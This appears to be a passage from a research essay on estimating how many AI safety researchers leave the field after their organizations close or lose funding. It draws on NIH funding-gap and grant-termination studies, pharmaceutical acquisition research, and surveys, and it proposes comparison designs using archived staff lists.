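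People who leave the field are harder to trace, which is why the counts for each organization are ranges. Tracing also makes it harder to compare closed organizations with surviving ones, because people who stayed at a surviving organization can be found on its current staff page, while everyone from a closed organization has to be found somewhere new. The closed group will therefore usually have more untraced members, even if equal numbers left the field.

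### The excess exit rate

The quantity wanted is the exit rate among displaced staff minus the exit rate among similar staff whose organization survived:

excess exit rate = (exits ÷ starting staff, closed organization) − (exits ÷ starting staff, surviving organization)

Both staff lists should date from the same time, before any trouble began, and the follow-up should last equally long for both.

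Suppose two research institutes each have 40 staff in January 2020, with a similar mix of senior and junior people. One closes in 2022 and the other survives. By January 2024, 14 people from the closed institute (35%) and 8 from the surviving one (20%) have left AI safety. The excess exit rate is 15 percentage points, or 6 people out of 40. On this estimate, the other 8 exits from the closed institute would have happened without the closure.

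Even with everyone traced, chance alone could explain a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. A researcher would need roughly 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 35%. All the cohorts counted so far, including the 40 or so staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2019, total fewer than 100 people.

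Comparison with ordinary turnover matters more when the count includes people who resigned. LSE's *When they leave declining firms highly skilled high tech workers* (2022) describes a study of inventors that counts people who left declining firms voluntarily as displaced, along with those who were laid off. The FHI count similarly includes anyone who left after the freeze began. This avoids guessing why each person resigned, but some of them would have resigned anyway, and only a comparison group can show how many.

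### When grant money arrives late

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American biomedical research, and its money sometimes comes late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied how these delays affected people working in the laboratories.

The study covered laboratories with a single R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent research project, both with and without a gap of more than 30 days in that grant. University payment records showed who worked in each laboratory, and earnings and tax records showed whether those people later had a job in the US.

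The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how employment changed from before the gap to after it among people in the interrupted laboratories, and subtracted the change among people in the uninterrupted ones. This removes the effect of any stable difference between the groups, such as the interrupted laboratories having always employed people who were more likely to go abroad. But the method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the interruption. If laboratories already in decline were more likely to have their money delayed, some of the measured effect would come from the decline.

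An interruption raised the probability of not working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. So roughly seven in ten of the people who weren't working in the US after an interruption would have been in that position without one. A list of destinations from the interrupted laboratories alone would have included all of these people and could have led readers to blame the delay for every exit.

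The increase also differed by rank. It was 6.1 points among trainees (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers) and about zero among faculty, which makes sense if universities keep paying professors during a funding gap while trainees' pay depends on the grant.

By contrast, people in the interrupted laboratories left universities sooner, but after two years departures from the uninterrupted laboratories had reached the same level. The interruption had mostly brought forward departures that would have happened anyway. A six-month study would have attributed those departures to the interruption, which is a good reason to follow the staff of a closed organization for at least two years.

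These figures measure losses to American employers, which aren't always losses to science, because a postdoc who moved to a laboratory in Germany counts as not working in the US. About half of the people whom the delays pushed out of US employment appear to have left permanently.

### When a company takes over a laboratory

The nearest parallel to the closure of a research team may be a takeover, because buyers often cut projects and dismiss researchers. After Glaxo bought Wellcome, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff.

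*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) used European patent records to follow inventors who had worked for drug companies between 1978 and 2015. After adjusting for factors including experience, past output and the size of the company's patent portfolio, the share of inventors who stopped patenting was 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points higher at companies that were acquired than at those that weren't. The share who moved to another company was 12.2 to 18.9 points higher.

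"Exit" here means filing no more patents, so it includes a chemist who became a manager or a teacher, or whose later research produced nothing to patent. Ornaghi and Cassi checked some of their inventors against LinkedIn and found the career histories fairly accurate, but this check can't show whether people who stopped patenting had also stopped doing research. Companies also don't choose takeover targets at random, although the results barely changed when Ornaghi and Cassi accounted for the targets' finances. They cite a lower estimate from a study by Wang, covering several industries, in which takeovers raised departures by 5.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

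Seniority protected these drug-company inventors less than it protected NIH-funded faculty. The most productive inventors were normally less likely to stop patenting, but a takeover raised the risk for them too. Few people in AI safety have tenure, so its senior researchers may be more like drug-company scientists than professors.

The study also found that inventors who moved to another laboratory produced about two fewer patents than similar scientists whose companies had not been bought, a fall of about 30%. Those who stayed at the acquired company produced nearly one fewer, and the decline came mainly from people who did not collaborate with the buyer's researchers. OpenAI's Mission Alignment employees were in a comparable position when the company moved them to other teams. How much they could still contribute may have depended on whether their new colleagues wanted to work with them.

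Researchers probably produce less after a closure partly because they lose their colleagues. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) compared life scientists' yearly output before and after they changed institutions. They attribute 50% to 60% of a scientist's output to the institution, and two thirds of that effect to the presence of star colleagues. If anything similar holds for agent foundations, splitting up the team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have reduced research output even if everybody had found another post the next day. But a move can also give a researcher better colleagues. Somebody who went from a small nonprofit to a large alignment team at Anthropic might well produce more.

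### The US grants terminated in 2025

The Trump administration's cuts to science might offer an even better test if their longer-term effects were known. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) counts 2,291 grants that NIH terminated between February and August 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Oliveira and colleagues expect the worst effects among graduate students, postdocs and assistant professors, who typically depend on one grant, but they acknowledge that the available data can't determine the longer-term effects.

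The terminated grants were far from a random sample. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) estimates that NIH's termination rate was 32 to 41 percentage points higher for awards concerning sexual and gender minorities than for other awards, after various adjustments. *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (CIDRAP News, 2026) reports on a survey of 941 investigators with terminated grants, in which those from racial minorities were nearly three times as likely as white men to have lost one for equity-related reasons. These researchers may have had a harder time finding a new job even if they had kept their grants, because other funders and universities were responding to the same politics. Comparing them with cancer researchers who kept their grants would therefore not separate the effect of losing a grant from the effect of the politics.

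It is also hard to say who lost funding. *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (Healthcare Brew, 2026) reports a survey by the news site Stat of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, in which 35% said all their money had come back after the initial cuts, 26% said some had and 27% said none had. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes similar confusion among doctoral students, whose fellowships went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements. A student whose fellowship came back after five months may already have taken another job.

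Most of the evidence so far concerns what researchers intend to do. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey that asked PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine how likely they were to stay in academia, and how likely they had thought it six months earlier. The share who thought it likely fell from 66% to 44% over those six months, according to the Harvard Gazette (*Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, 2026).

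About a quarter of the respondents had already answered one of the questions, on satisfaction with their PhD, before the end of 2024, and their earlier answers showed no sign that people were remembering the past as rosier than it was. Non-response is a bigger worry, because only 916 of more than 13,000 people replied, about 7%, and anxious people may have been more likely to reply. Sadun herself cautioned that people don't always do what they say they will.

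*Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) had a much higher response rate, 34%, among holders of NIH awards for early-career scientists. Of the 1,904 who answered, 18% said they were much less likely to continue doing research than a year before, and another 52% said they were somewhat less likely. Only 42% reported any disruption to their funding, so more than a quarter of respondents had become less likely to stay in research without reporting a disruption to their own funding.

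A smaller survey also found that more researchers expected harm to their careers than reported it. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026), 43% of early-career astrobiologists said delays to ROSES, a NASA grant programme, had affected their careers, while 89% expected delayed or cancelled government funding to affect their careers in future.

This complicates any comparison between people who lost a grant and people who kept one. If the cuts also frightened people who kept their grants, some of them will have left too, and the difference between the groups will understate the total effect of the cuts. The same could happen in AI safety, where staff at a surviving nonprofit may start looking for other work after watching a similar one close.

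Shalev and colleagues also found that the odds of being much less likely to continue were 2.6 times as high for postdocs as for associate professors, after adjusting for field, age and other characteristics. The raw shares were much closer, at 22% of postdocs and 19% of associate professors, and the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 1.35 to 4.88. Like the NIH delay study, the survey therefore suggests that junior staff are more exposed, but it is weaker evidence of how much more.

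It is easier to count actual job losses than to find out what the workers did next. Scientific American (2026) reported from official data that by early 2026 more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related subjects had lost or left their jobs because of cuts to the federal workforce, but the total doesn't show where they went. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports that a third of the 367 NIH grant holders in a Massachusetts survey had laid off workers. Those workers are the closest equivalent to displaced AI safety staff, but the survey covered only their former bosses, so it can't show what happened to them.

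### How far this applies to AI safety

Many AI safety researchers have also depended on short contracts or single grants. FHI hired people for two or three years, like the postdocs in the NIH study. An independent researcher with one grant from the Long-Term Future Fund is at least as vulnerable to losing funding as a laboratory with a single R01, and has no university to cover a gap. In both cases, the loss would probably hurt junior researchers most. The NIH study concerned delays, whereas a closure is permanent, so the effect on AI safety staff could be larger.

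Demand for the researchers' work is the main reason to expect a smaller effect. The funders on Manifund's list were expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so someone who lost a safety job in 2026 had more places to apply than someone who lost one a year earlier, provided the new funding was for work that matched their skills.

High pay at AI companies is harder to allow for. It also attracts staff at surviving nonprofits, so it should raise the ordinary exit rate, and it increases the excess only if losing a job makes people more willing to accept an offer. Suppose that over two years such offers draw 15% of staff out of the field from a surviving nonprofit and 20% from a closed one. High pay would then account for many exits at both, but add only 5 percentage points to the excess. If the offers are for safety work, and those jobs count as staying in the field,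 high pay may even reduce the excess by giving displaced staff a way to stay.

Commitment to the cause should make people search longer before giving up. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, was living on his savings when he applied for funding for his genetics project. But his case also shows that committed people may leave the field because they have changed their minds about what would help, which could happen even at a healthy organization.

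The NIH study counts a move abroad as a loss, but a researcher who leaves a safety job in Berkeley for one in London has stayed in the field. Displaced foreign staff who want to stay in the field may still find it harder, because someone whose visa depends on an employer may not be able to wait six months for a grant. In *Existential dread* (2026), a survey of physicists about the federal cuts, a graduate student described hurrying to finish research before a visa or funding problem arose.

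These differences suggest that closures raise the exit rate slightly for engineers who can test AI models, and more for junior staff, independent theorists and others with few possible employers. This is a guess based on other fields, and only a direct comparison could check it.

### A comparison that could be made now

Archived staff pages would supply the starting lists. FHI's list should date from 2019, before the hiring freeze, and could be compared with one from its sister institute at Cambridge. The Center for AI Policy's list from early 2025 could be compared with lists from the seven other advocacy groups that its former staff member described. Five of those groups were also looking for money, which makes them a better match than a well-funded organization would be. OpenAI's dissolved teams could be compared with safety teams at other AI companies.

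The researcher would record each person's role, seniority and time at the organization, then find their work two and five years later. Someone else should sort the later jobs into the counting rule's groups without knowing which organization each person came from. Otherwise, they might be more likely to call a borderline job an exit when the person came from a closed organization. The researcher should report the results with and without safety jobs at AI companies, and with untraced people counted first as exits and then as non-exits.

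That last step could make the answer very imprecise. In the invented example, suppose a search finds 11 of the closed institute's 14 leavers and leaves 6 of its people untraced. At the survivor, it finds 7 of the 8 leavers and leaves 2 people untraced. The excess exit rate could then be anywhere from 5 to 25 percentage points, even before allowing for chance.

The small number of closures is a more basic weakness. FHI's governance team left and became independent as a group, so its ten or so members aren't separate pieces of evidence about what happens to displaced researchers. Adding another institute would help much more than adding people from the same one, but only a handful of closed AI safety organizations have a usable staff list. Some, such as Arkose, may have no good comparison.

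Surviving organizations are also a selected group. They may have survived because they had better managers or more employable staff, and these advantages would also help their people find safety jobs after leaving. Comparing against organizations that nearly closed would reduce this problem. Apart Research, which had to raise money at the last minute in 2025, is one candidate.

The two groups may also affect each other. If a surviving organization hires a researcher from a closed institute instead of an outside applicant, the researcher stays in the field, but the applicant may give up on it. Neither organization's staff list would include the applicant.

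The Long-Term Future Fund's records might allow a better test, closer in design to the NIH study. The fund cut its grants sharply in 2025. Researchers whose one-year grants ended in early 2024 could apply for renewal under ordinary conditions, but most of those whose grants ended in early 2025 could not. A grant's end date probably has little to do with the quality of the work. If the 2025 group left AI safety more often over the next two years than the 2024 group did, the drop in grants would be a likely cause.

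More salaried safety jobs may have been open in 2025 than in 2024, which would make even that comparison understate the damage. The fund also hasn't explained why it made fewer grants. If it was because fewer people applied, some of its researchers may have left before their money ran out. The fund's former managers have the applications, so they could check whether the number fell.
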